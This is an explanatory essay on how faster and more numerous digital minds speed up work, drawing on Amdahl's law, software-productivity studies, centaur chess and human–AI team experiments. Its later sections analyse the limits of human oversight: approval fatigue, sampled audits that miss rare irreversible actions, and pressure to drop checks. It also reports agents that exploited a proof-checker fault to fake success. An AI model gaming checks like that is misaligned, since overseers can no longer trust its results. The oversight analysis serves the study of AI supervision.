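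Real connections are slower than light, so the distances would be shorter in practice. At 1,000 times normal speed, the one-microsecond message between neighbouring chips in Erdil's model would take most of the time allowed. But many axons carry signals much more slowly than 120 metres per second, so an emulation could take longer to send many of its signals.

Language models also run far below the speed limit set by light, which travels 300 metres in a microsecond. A signal could in principle travel between two chips a metre apart in about three nanoseconds. If each of the Llama model's 320 exchanges per token took 10 nanoseconds, communication alone would allow about 300,000 tokens per second, but reading and arithmetic would then limit the speed.

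Language models can use more energy moving data than calculating with it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching eight bytes from a separate memory chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. At those rates, reading 49 gigabytes of weights for a single user would take 8 to 16 joules per token, while 98 billion operations at three picojoules each would take about 0.3 joules. These figures are for older chips, and newer memory uses less energy, but the difference helps explain the appeal of keeping weights next to the processor.

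Physics allows much more efficient computers than these. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. An operation that erases 100 bits would therefore need at least about one three-millionth of a picojoule. At that limit, the emulation that needed a terawatt would need about 300 kilowatts. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use even less, but only by running slowly.

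## When do speed and numbers produce faster results?

In most projects, a digital mind can speed up only some of the work. Suppose a team improving a battery needs 90 days for design and calculation and 10 days for charging and discharging test cells. If a digital mind does the thinking 1,000 times as fast, the 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the testing still takes 10 days. The project takes 10.09 days instead of 100, so it finishes about 9.9 times as fast.

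The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, for computers with many processors. If *f* is the share of the original time that someone can accelerate, and *n* is the factor by which they accelerate it, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

For the battery, *f* is 0.9 and *n* is 1,000, so the speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. If the tests took one day in 100, *f* would be 0.99 and the speed-up would be about 91. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *n* becomes, so the limit is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. A mind ten times as fast as the team would finish the battery 5.3 times as fast. A mind a million times as fast would save only about two hours more than one a thousand times as fast.

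Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to do the same tasks as a large group of experts in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone can achieve this only if thinking takes up at least 90 per cent of the experts' time.

The share *f* is usually smaller for extra copies than for extra speed. Suppose the battery team spends 60 of its 90 days on separate calculations and the other 30 on steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand copies could finish the separate calculations in under two hours, but the dependent steps would still take 30 days and the tests would still take 10. The project would finish only 2.5 times as fast, even if co-ordinating the copies took no time.

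### Larger problems instead of shorter times

Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same size. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with more computing power often take on a larger job. In Sotala's summary, adding data enlarges the part of a problem that processors can share, while the serial part stays about the same.

The battery team could therefore keep its 100-day schedule and use the 90 days of thinking to examine 1,000 times as many designs. The original team would need 90,010 days to do the same work, so by this measure the speed-up is about 900. Gustafson's formula is

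scaled speed-up = (1 − *f*) + *fn*

where *f* is now the share of time that the faster system spends on the accelerated work.

Both calculations are correct, but 9.9 applies if someone wants the same battery sooner, and 900 applies if they want a wider search by the original deadline. The wider search may not produce a much better battery, because the team may already have examined the most promising designs. A weather service can benefit more from extra computation, because tomorrow's forecast has a fixed deadline and a more detailed calculation can make it more accurate.

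### What limits different tasks

The table shows how much each property of a digital mind helps with five kinds of task.

| What limits the task | Example | Copying | Direct connection | Faster thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent reasoning | a long proof | little | little | a lot |
| Independent search | checking a million known compounds in a database | a lot | a lot, if reading the data is slow | a lot |
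| Physical experiment | growing bacteria | some, with enough equipment | some, by cutting delays between steps | only in planning and analysis |
| Construction | building a chip factory | little without more machines | some, by controlling machines closely | mainly in design |
| Waiting for people | a regulator's approval | little | little | almost none |

Speed is more versatile than numbers, because a fast mind can do independent tasks one after another, while copies cannot do dependent steps at the same time. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately might be only a little faster than one, because they would probably all start with the same search terms and read the same pages. They would do much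 better with a list of 1,000 places to look, because each could check 100 of them. The guide notes that people in a group may also have different knowledge and approaches, but exact copies would not have this advantage at first.

In a laboratory, the time saved depends on the number of rounds of experiments. Suppose biologists are trying to make a bacterium produce more of a drug. Each batch takes a week to grow, and the biologists then spend a week analysing it and choosing the next change, so 20 rounds take 40 weeks. A digital mind that did the analysis and chose the next change in seconds would cut this to 20 weeks. Thinking even faster would not help unless it also changed the experiments.

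### Speed and quality

All these examples assume that the mind can do the thinking required. Vinge's sped-up dog might never reach a human insight, however long it thought, though he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired its mind first. In Amdahl's terms, a step that a mind cannot do takes forever at any speed, so one missing idea can hold up an entire project.

Bostrom makes a similar distinction, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and is best at work that they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thinks each kind is suited to different tasks, but that any of them could eventually build the others. A fast human-level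 mind might therefore design a better mind to solve a problem it could not solve itself.

This indirect route is open only to minds that can do research on minds. A dog cannot, so even a very fast dog would not build a cleverer mind. People can do such research, but no one knows whether human ability is enough to design a mind of much higher quality, even with thousands of years to think.

Genewein and colleagues update Vinge's question by asking whether a current model could work out general relativity if developers trained it on as much text as usual, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton onward. They think this is highly improbable, because the model would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Their "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form new ones from raw data.

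This is a thought experiment, so it cannot settle the matter. Human scientists started from that same knowledge and reached relativity, but it took them more than two centuries of observation as well as thought. AI systems have also gone beyond what people had written down, for example by finding faster methods of multiplying matrices. But a computer can check such a method immediately, while a new law of physics has to be checked against measurements. Even a mind that could form the right concepts might have to wait for those measurements.

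### Evidence from software

Software should be a favourable case for digital minds, because building a program requires no laboratory or factory. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

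The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which can complete an assigned task without supervision. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage | Activity relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
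| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to later stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. Their economic model estimates an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the AI tools' output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily at all. In a simple version of such a model, with equal weight on the amount of code *x* and the amount of human work *h*,

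output = [(*x*<sup>−3</sup> + *h*<sup>−3</sup>) / 2]<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If *x* and *h* both start at 1, so does output. Raising *x* to 2.8 while *h* stays the same raises output by 24 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. This limit is stricter than Amdahl's law, which would allow output to double if coding originally took up half the time.

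The developers chose whether to use AI, so they may have adopted it just as they got busier. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two coding products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 per cent, compared with 109 per cent for interactive AI agents. Busier periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the increase.

The 30 per cent figure could understate the eventual effect on releases. It leaves out autonomous agents, because they could not publish releases themselves, and releases were still rising gradually during the study. The counts do not measure quality. If AI tools write longer code for the same purpose, the 17-fold increase in lines exaggerates how much more the developers accomplished.

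Finished programs also need users. The study found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces it examined, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people need time to discover them, but the data don't show which. Faster programming would not remove any delay in discovering apps.

One large project shows how quickly many instances of an AI model can write code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the creator of Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that he ran 64 instances of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in four groups of 16. They rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, or roughly three lines per second, and each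 set of changes went through two reviews designed to find faults. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that kept the new version from compiling.

Rewriting the code took less than a fifth of the 11 days. Even if it had been instantaneous, the port would have taken nine days, which is only 1.2 times as fast. General release took longer. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, but when Willison (2026) checked on 19 July, the latest standard release of Bun on GitHub still dated from 12 May, and other users could get the Rust version only as an early test release.

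Sumner works at Anthropic and used a model that the company had not yet released, so he is describing his own employer's product. A port also suits many copies unusually well, because the old program already defines what the new one should do and different instances can translate different files at the same time. Designing a new program of that size would involve far more decisions that depend on one another.

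Research has more stages than coding that people or experiments can delay. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. That finding is consistent with a lasting increase of 50 per cent, which would still be valuable but much smaller than the increases in coding speed.

### The case for bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread no faster than people and organisations can change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign buildings and the flow of work. On this view, AI could be as important as the internet and still spread slowly enough for societies to adapt.

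This argument is strongest for hospitals, schools and governments, where a new method has to fit existing staff, laws and equipment. It is weaker for a new firm run entirely by AI systems, which would have no existing practices to change. But even that firm would have to wait for customers, suppliers and regulators.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so maintaining the same rate of progress takes more and more effort. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a researcher gives the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In an early experiment that led to a Nobel Prize, researchers attached a few wires to a piece of graphene and measured it at low temperature. A few years later, a publishable experiment might require stacking perfectly clean sheets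 of graphene and boron nitride, placing wires at exact points and removing the material underneath.

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They argue that the number of digital researchers could grow 18-fold in little more than a year if effective computing power keeps growing tenfold annually, or within hours if a company moves chips from other work. An 18-fold increase over 45 years averages less than 7 per cent a year. A shortage of researchers is therefore unlikely to keep progress from continuing at its historical pace, though the extra researchers might not have enough laboratories.

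Some problems get harder much more quickly as they grow. Suppose a planner checks every combination of delivery routes, and each additional customer doubles the number of combinations. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only about ten more customers in the same time, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested that intelligence itself might meet a "wall" of this kind, as Brundage (2015) reports in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. However, good shortcuts often find nearly the best route with far less calculation, and better thinking may produce better shortcuts.

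Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence: a shortage of training data, the cost of chips and energy, the limits of neural networks, the increasing difficulty of research, the abstraction barrier, the difficulty of evaluating superhuman work, and a deliberate slowdown. They suggest ways around each one but leave open how serious it will be. The data shortage, the limits of neural networks and the abstraction barrier matter mainly for building better minds, so they would not prevent many fast copies of an existing mind from outpacing people at work it can already do.

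Existing minds also depend on evaluation, because fast work saves little time if nobody can tell whether it is right. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent exploited a fault in the automatic proof checker to replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon did the same. More agents and more speed would have produced more false successes until someone repaired the checker. People are limited as checkers too, and reviewing code by hand is especially slow.

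### How better thinking could shrink the rest

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a job as fixed, but people can often redesign the job. In the battery example, once a digital mind has cut the thinking to two hours, halving the 10 days of tests would almost double the speed of the project again. So the team would have good reason to spend its money on testing equipment instead of more computing power.

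Companies can also reorganise their staff. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to use smaller teams and move people to the later stages of software development, such as merging changes, publishing releases and maintaining products. AI tools could also prepare approvals or summarise meetings. This reorganisation resembles the redesign of factories around electric motors. It supports both sides of the debate because the gains can grow well beyond 30 per cent, but the changes take time.

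The biologists in the earlier example could finish in less than 20 weeks by growing five variants in each batch, which might reduce the number of rounds from 20 to eight. A digital mind could also simulate possible changes, reject the ones that would probably fail, and learn more from each result. If that halved the remaining rounds to four, the project would take four weeks instead of 40, a tenfold speed-up, even though each batch of bacteria still took a week to grow.

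Each method has limits. Growing more variants takes more equipment, and a human team with the same equipment could grow just as many. The digital mind's advantage is that it can analyse five times as much data without falling behind. Simulation works only where scientists understand the process well enough to predict it. Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can precisely simulate new organisms or complex weather over long periods. Better analysis can reduce the number of trials only so far, because a drug that seems safe after a week may still cause harm after a year.

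Faster thinking speeds up a project more if it can also replace some of the physical work. This is more likely in chip design, where engineers already test designs in software, than in a study of ageing.

### The speed explosion

In computer design, digital researchers could use their faster thinking to build faster computers, which would let them think faster still and develop the next computer sooner. Sotala describes this process as a speed explosion.

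Suppose the first new generation of computers takes 18 months to design and six months to build, and each generation doubles the researchers' speed. The table shows how long successive generations would take.

| Generation | Design only | Design and construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 15 months |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 2.3 months | 8.3 months |
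| 10 | about 1 day | 6 months |
| Total for all ten | 3 years | 8 years |

If design were the only delay, the total would never exceed three years, no matter how many generations followed. The researchers' speed would become infinite in a finite time, as the community's does in Solomonoff's equations. With construction included, ten generations take eight years instead of the 20 they would take if the researchers never got faster. After that, speed doubles about every six months, which is four times the original pace and the maximum under Amdahl's law when construction takes a quarter of the original time.

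Progress would slow further if thinking sped up less than hardware did. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, doubling memory bandwidth makes a language model only about 26 per cent faster, so each generation would cut design time by about a fifth instead of half. Research could also keep getting harder. An 18-fold increase in researchers over 45 years works out to about 14 per cent more researchers for each two-year doubling. If the thinking needed to design each generation also grew at that rate, design time would fall by only about 10 per cent per generation. If it grew by about 26 per cent, design time would not fall at all.

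Sotala expects a speed explosion to continue until it meets a bottleneck such as construction time or a fundamental physical limit. Genewein and colleagues add that digital researchers would have to wait for experiments, which may also grow larger. They expect such growth to follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then levelling off, but say nobody knows where the levelling would begin.

Extra copies could design different parts of a computer at the same time, and direct connections to machines could let them run factories with fewer pauses. They would still have to wait for a building's foundations to set before finishing it. By the tenth generation, the researchers in the table would think roughly 1,000 times as fast as at the start, so six months of construction would give them about 500 years of thinking time, some of which they could use to look for a quicker way to build.

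## Can people with better tools keep pace?

A company can often use the same AI systems as its rivals. If an AI system can find a new alloy in a day, a metals company can run that system while its engineers decide which alloys to look for. So the fair comparison is between an AI system working alone and people using the same system.

In this comparison, both sides benefit from copying, direct connection and faster thinking. The company can run a thousand instances, connect them to its furnaces and pay for the fastest chips. It can fall behind only at the steps that still need a person. How far it falls behind depends on how long those steps take, how often they occur and whether they improve the work.

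### What an approval costs

OpenAI claims speedups of up to 14 times for Ultrafast mode. At that speed, a system that waits ten minutes for approval could have used the time to do work that previously took it 140 minutes. If the supervisor has just gone home and approval takes eight hours, the system could have done work that previously took 112 hours, or more than four and a half days.

By Amdahl's law, the effect on a whole project depends on how much work the system does between approvals. If that work used to take a time *T*, each approval takes *a*, and the system now runs *k* times as fast, then

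overall speed-up = (*T* + *a*) / (*T*/*k* + *a*)

The table uses a ten-minute approval and a 14-fold speed-up.

| Work between approvals, at the old speed | Old time, with approval | New time, with approval | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10.7 minutes | 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 70 minutes | 14.3 minutes | 4.9 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours 10 minutes | 44 minutes | 11.1 |
| 40 hours | 40 hours 10 minutes | 3 hours 1 minute | 13.3 |

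A manager who approves one plan for every 40 hours of work loses only about 5 per cent of the speed-up, while one who approves every small step loses most of it. These figures assume that a manager can judge any amount of work in ten minutes.

Companies can also reduce the waiting. A night shift of supervisors would prevent the eight-hour delay. The system could work on other projects while it waits, which keeps the chips busy but does not finish the first project sooner. It could also continue without waiting for an answer and discard the work if the supervisor says no. If supervisors accept 95 per cent of requests, this avoids 95 per cent of the delays. It suits software, where a programmer can restore an earlier version, but not surgery, which often cannot be undone.

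### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out a detailed version of this arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could consist of many services, including services that develop new ones, rather than one general agent with its own goals. In the definition that Sotala (2020) quotes, a service produces a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in a bounded time. If a client wanted a bridge designed, one service could turn a conversation with the client into technical requirements, another could propose designs, and others could simulate and score the designs before the client chose one.

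Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in AI research. Participation means doing some of the research work, which can delay the process. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring means watching for danger so that someone can intervene. He argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research process, so they need not slow it down. For example, AI systems could test new training methods day and night while researchers review the results once a week and decide what to fund next.

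This would slow the research very little as long as it was going in a useful direction. But if the systems took a wrong turn just after a weekly review, then by the next one they could waste work that would have taken 14 weeks at the old speed. Monitoring also causes delays whenever someone stops the process to investigate. Drexler limits the argument to basic AI research, such as finding better algorithms. He expects many practical applications to need repeated development with extensive human involvement, so it does not follow from the argument that people could direct those without delay.

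For decisions outside research, Drexler separates tactics from strategy. He expects competition to push people to hand fast tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, to AI systems. Strategy usually allows time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. People can also approve in advance a strategy that includes very fast responses. Drexler's example is United States nuclear strategy, which provides for a swift counterstrike even though officials have revised the strategy over decades. In an emergency, a leader could pick quickly from a short list of options.

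This depends on his expectation that surprises requiring a completely new strategy within seconds will be rare. Such surprises might become more common if rival AI systems kept changing their strategies at machine speed.

Drexler returned to the proposal four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this still fitted his account, because developers adapt general models to particular roles. But he also wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that their development seemed likely even though he saw no persuasive argument that they were more valuable. Bounded services are therefore an option, and Drexler does not predict that everyone will choose them.

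### What happened in chess

A human step adds delay, but it could be worth the wait if it improved the result. Human help seems to have improved play for some years in freestyle (or centaur) chess, in which players can use any computer program during a game. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* reports the economist Tyler Cowen's account that in 2008, a person with a computer was generally better than a computer alone over a 90-minute game. The person could rule out some moves so that the computer spent its time on better ones, and could compare the advice of different programs.

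The data from that period are mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 results from freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by computers alone in the same years, using Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 best scores for matching Stockfish's moves, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Many of the computers had more time per game, which may explain some of that difference.

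The advantage did not last. People had mainly helped by choosing which program to follow when programs disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). That choice still matters because strong programs work differently, but another program now makes it.

People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move and can use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In one game, the programs of the time recommended a move that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs to calculate.

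He has since won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, whereas the winner of the fifth had 12 more. One of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end without anyone winning a game.

These draws do not prove that people contribute nothing, because when both sides play almost perfectly, neither a person nor a better computer can find a win. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests with low confidence that people still help by telling the computer which openings to analyse. A better test would be to enter programs without human partners in the same tournaments. Chess also has a fixed aim, so it cannot show whether people should keep choosing the goals.

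### Experiments with human and AI teams

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and teams of both on many other tasks. Most of the AI systems were older types that did not generate text or images. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

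*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI at a task, teams of people and AI beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. The teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. The team would be expected to score 69 per cent if people replaced the AI's answer with their own in a random 22 per cent of cases. People corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but they must have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a radiology experiment in which AI predictions did not improve doctors' average performance. The doctors gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement.

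Newer AI systems have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and summarise experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. But teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

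The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the gap to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because luck partly determines whether the person or the AI scores better alone. The experiments varied greatly, and the researchers checked only small samples of their agents' work.

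People and AI did better together when they divided the work between them. People performed about as well as the AI on creative tasks, but the AI was clearly better at decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns may have other causes, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Still, the patterns fit Drexler's proposal better than they fit having a person review every answer. When the AI is already better at a decision, human review may slow the work and make the result less accurate.

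Neither the experiments nor OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations directly tests the choice of goals. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, and the company did not test whether its agents could have chosen equally good ones.

### Brain–computer interfaces

Another way to keep pace would be to make the human step faster. A *brain–computer interface* detects brain activity and uses it to control a computer. Implants can perform much better than interfaces that need no surgery, such as the one researchers compared with a mouse. In a speech implant, electrodes record from the brain areas that control the mouth and throat while a paralysed person tries to speak. A neural network estimates which speech sounds the person is attempting, and a language model helps choose the most likely words.

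*A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger et al., 2023) reported decoding speech at 78 words per minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) reported up to 97.5 per cent accuracy at about 32 words per minute. At five bits per word, 78 words per minute is 6.5 bits per second before allowing for errors, less than an advanced typist's 10 bits per second.

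A perfect speech implant would be as fast as ordinary speech, about 13 bits per second by Bergey and DeDeo's estimate for conversation. It would greatly help someone who cannot speak, but it would not let a supervisor who already can communicate any faster. If the supervisor spends almost ten minutes reading a request and one second clicking "approve", an implant that replaced the click would save at most one second.

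An implant could help more where fractions of a second matter. It might save the remote driver in the example the 50 milliseconds needed to move a hand. The vehicle would then travel 4 metres before braking instead of 5, but the driver's brain would still need the other 200 milliseconds.

More electrodes would let more information out of the brain, but they would not make its neurons work faster. Jiang suggests that people may have a faster inner stream of plans. This leaves some room for improvement, because an implant might be able to read those plans directly. Speech implants do not test this idea, since they detect attempts to speak.

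### Replacing the brain gradually

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) considers a more radical solution in *Mind Uploading*. He writes that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". In one method, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, and then takes over its work, perhaps by sending signals to a computer by radio. Other devices do the same until they have replaced every neuron.

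This would not make the person faster during the process, because each device has to match the old neuron's responses, including their speed, or it would disrupt the neurons around it. Large gains would have to wait until little or none of the biological brain was left. People would therefore keep pace this way only by becoming digital minds, as in Moravec's version of the idea. A digital mind that ran 14 times as fast as a living brain could complete a ten-minute approval in 43 seconds.

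Whether anyone should want this depends partly on whether they would remain conscious. Chalmers argues that they probably would. He thinks consciousness is very unlikely to vanish suddenly when a device replaces a single neuron. He also finds it implausible that consciousness would fade gradually, because people would then lose much of their experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. But the devices copy the brain's behaviour, so people would say that nothing had changed either way, and their reports could not settle the question.

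### Competition to remove the human step

Even if people can keep pace by supervising less often, competition may push them to stop supervising altogether. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells a self-described speculative story about how this could happen. At first, a company's staff carefully check an AI system's advertisements. After months or years without needing to correct anything, the company drops the checks to save time. It then gives the system vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to those that do. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect that tasks that still need people would become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

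This pressure is stronger when the human step occurs more often. With the numbers in the table, a company that seeks approval after every 10 minutes of work at the old speed would be 15 times as fast without the approval step. One that seeks approval after every 40 hours would be only 6 per cent faster, and might decide that the extra speed was not worth the risk.

Drexler agrees with Hendrycks about fast tactical decisions but not about strategy. He expects senior leaders to keep their authority, because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. Hendrycks expects AI systems to eventually make the high-level decisions now reserved for chief executives and politicians. They disagree mainly about whether a rival could gain much by making strategic decisions faster.

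Laws can also require a human step. Drexler points out that law, regulation and institutional rules typically require human oversight in parts of medical research, so oversight there is part of the task. If a rule binds every company in a market, none can gain an advantage by removing that step. But the rule would not bind companies or armies in countries that lack it.

Liability can have a similar effect. Suppose an approval costs $5 and prevents $100,000 of damage once in 10,000 cases. It prevents $10 of damage on average, so a company should keep it if it has to pay for the damage, but saves $5 each time by removing it if others bear the loss. Customers may also insist on a person, for example if patients want a doctor to confirm a diagnosis.

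A good record does not always justify removing a check. If a system makes no mistakes in 1,000 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. If each mistake cost $100,000, the average loss could be as much as $300 per case, far more than the $5 approval. But Hendrycks's argument requires only that enough companies drop the check and grow faster, even if they are wrong to do so.

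Companies could also follow a rule requiring approval but spend less time on each approval. If approvals came after every 10 minutes of work at the old speed, cutting each approval from 10 minutes to 10 seconds would make the company about 12 times as fast, and a person would still approve every action.

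## Can people supervise minds that are faster and more numerous than they are?

Suppose a company uses AI instances to pay its invoices. A manager could approve every payment before it is made. The instances could instead pay without asking, while someone watches the payments as they happen and can freeze the account. Or accountants could check a sample of the payments at the end of the month.

Approval prevents a bad payment if the manager spots it, but every payment has to wait. Watching avoids the wait but helps only if the watcher can react before the money is gone. An audit delays nothing and can reveal patterns that no single payment shows, but it comes too late to stop the payments it examines. A company can combine these methods, for instance by requiring approval for large payments and auditing small ones.

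### How many reviewers it takes

The number of people a company needs depends on how much the instances do and how much of it people check:

reviewers = instances × actions per hour × share reviewed × hours per review

Suppose 1,000 instances each take six consequential actions an hour, and each action takes a person two minutes to review. One person can review 30 actions an hour, so checking all 6,000 would take 200 reviewers at a time. If the instances ran day and night, that would require about 840 people on 40-hour weeks. If the instances acted 14 times as often, it would take 2,800 reviewers at a time.

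Checking a random 1 per cent takes only two reviewers, but they have a 99 per cent chance of missing any single bad action. They are more likely to catch faults that recur. If a fault occurs 69 times, they have an even chance of seeing it at least once, and after 300 occurrences the chance is 95 per cent. If one action in 1,000 has the fault, the instances produce six examples an hour, so 69 of them take about half a day. Copying helps the reviewers, because instances with the same weights tend to repeat the same mistakes. But a 1 per cent sample gives almost no protection against one action that does irreversible damage.

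One person who tried to watch all 6,000 actions an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each.

Reading the reasoning behind the actions would take far more people. At Ultrafast mode's maximum of 750 tokens per second, one instance writes about 560 words per second. A person who reads 240 words per minute reads four per second, so about 140 people would be needed to keep up with one instance. They could read a summary instead, but an AI system would probably have to write it, and the readers would depend on that system to report anything that had gone wrong.

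### What happens to human attention

The staffing formula assumes that reviewers pay attention all day. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is unrealistic for people who supervise automated industrial plants. Even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead. Someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working, but an operator who has seen it work for a long time will not check it closely. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

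Speed makes supervision harder. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. But companies often install such computers because human judgement is not good enough for the job, and Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor then has an impossible task.

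Operators of automated systems also lose skills they stop using, yet they still have to handle emergencies, the hardest part of the work. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A sped-up AI system could do hours of work in that time.

People who supervise AI agents often have too much to look at, whereas Bainbridge's operators had too little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. At two minutes each, five requests take 10 minutes and 500 take almost 17 hours. To finish 500 in a working day, a reviewer has to rush or approve some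 unread, so asking for more approvals can make supervision less effective.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents do more than their supervisors can review. It warns that this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails, because approvals continue even when nobody is really checking the work.

### A company that doubled its output

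*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how this pressure affected a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each completed. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total output grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

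| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments per month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If the percentages in the table apply to the same period as the growth in output, the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

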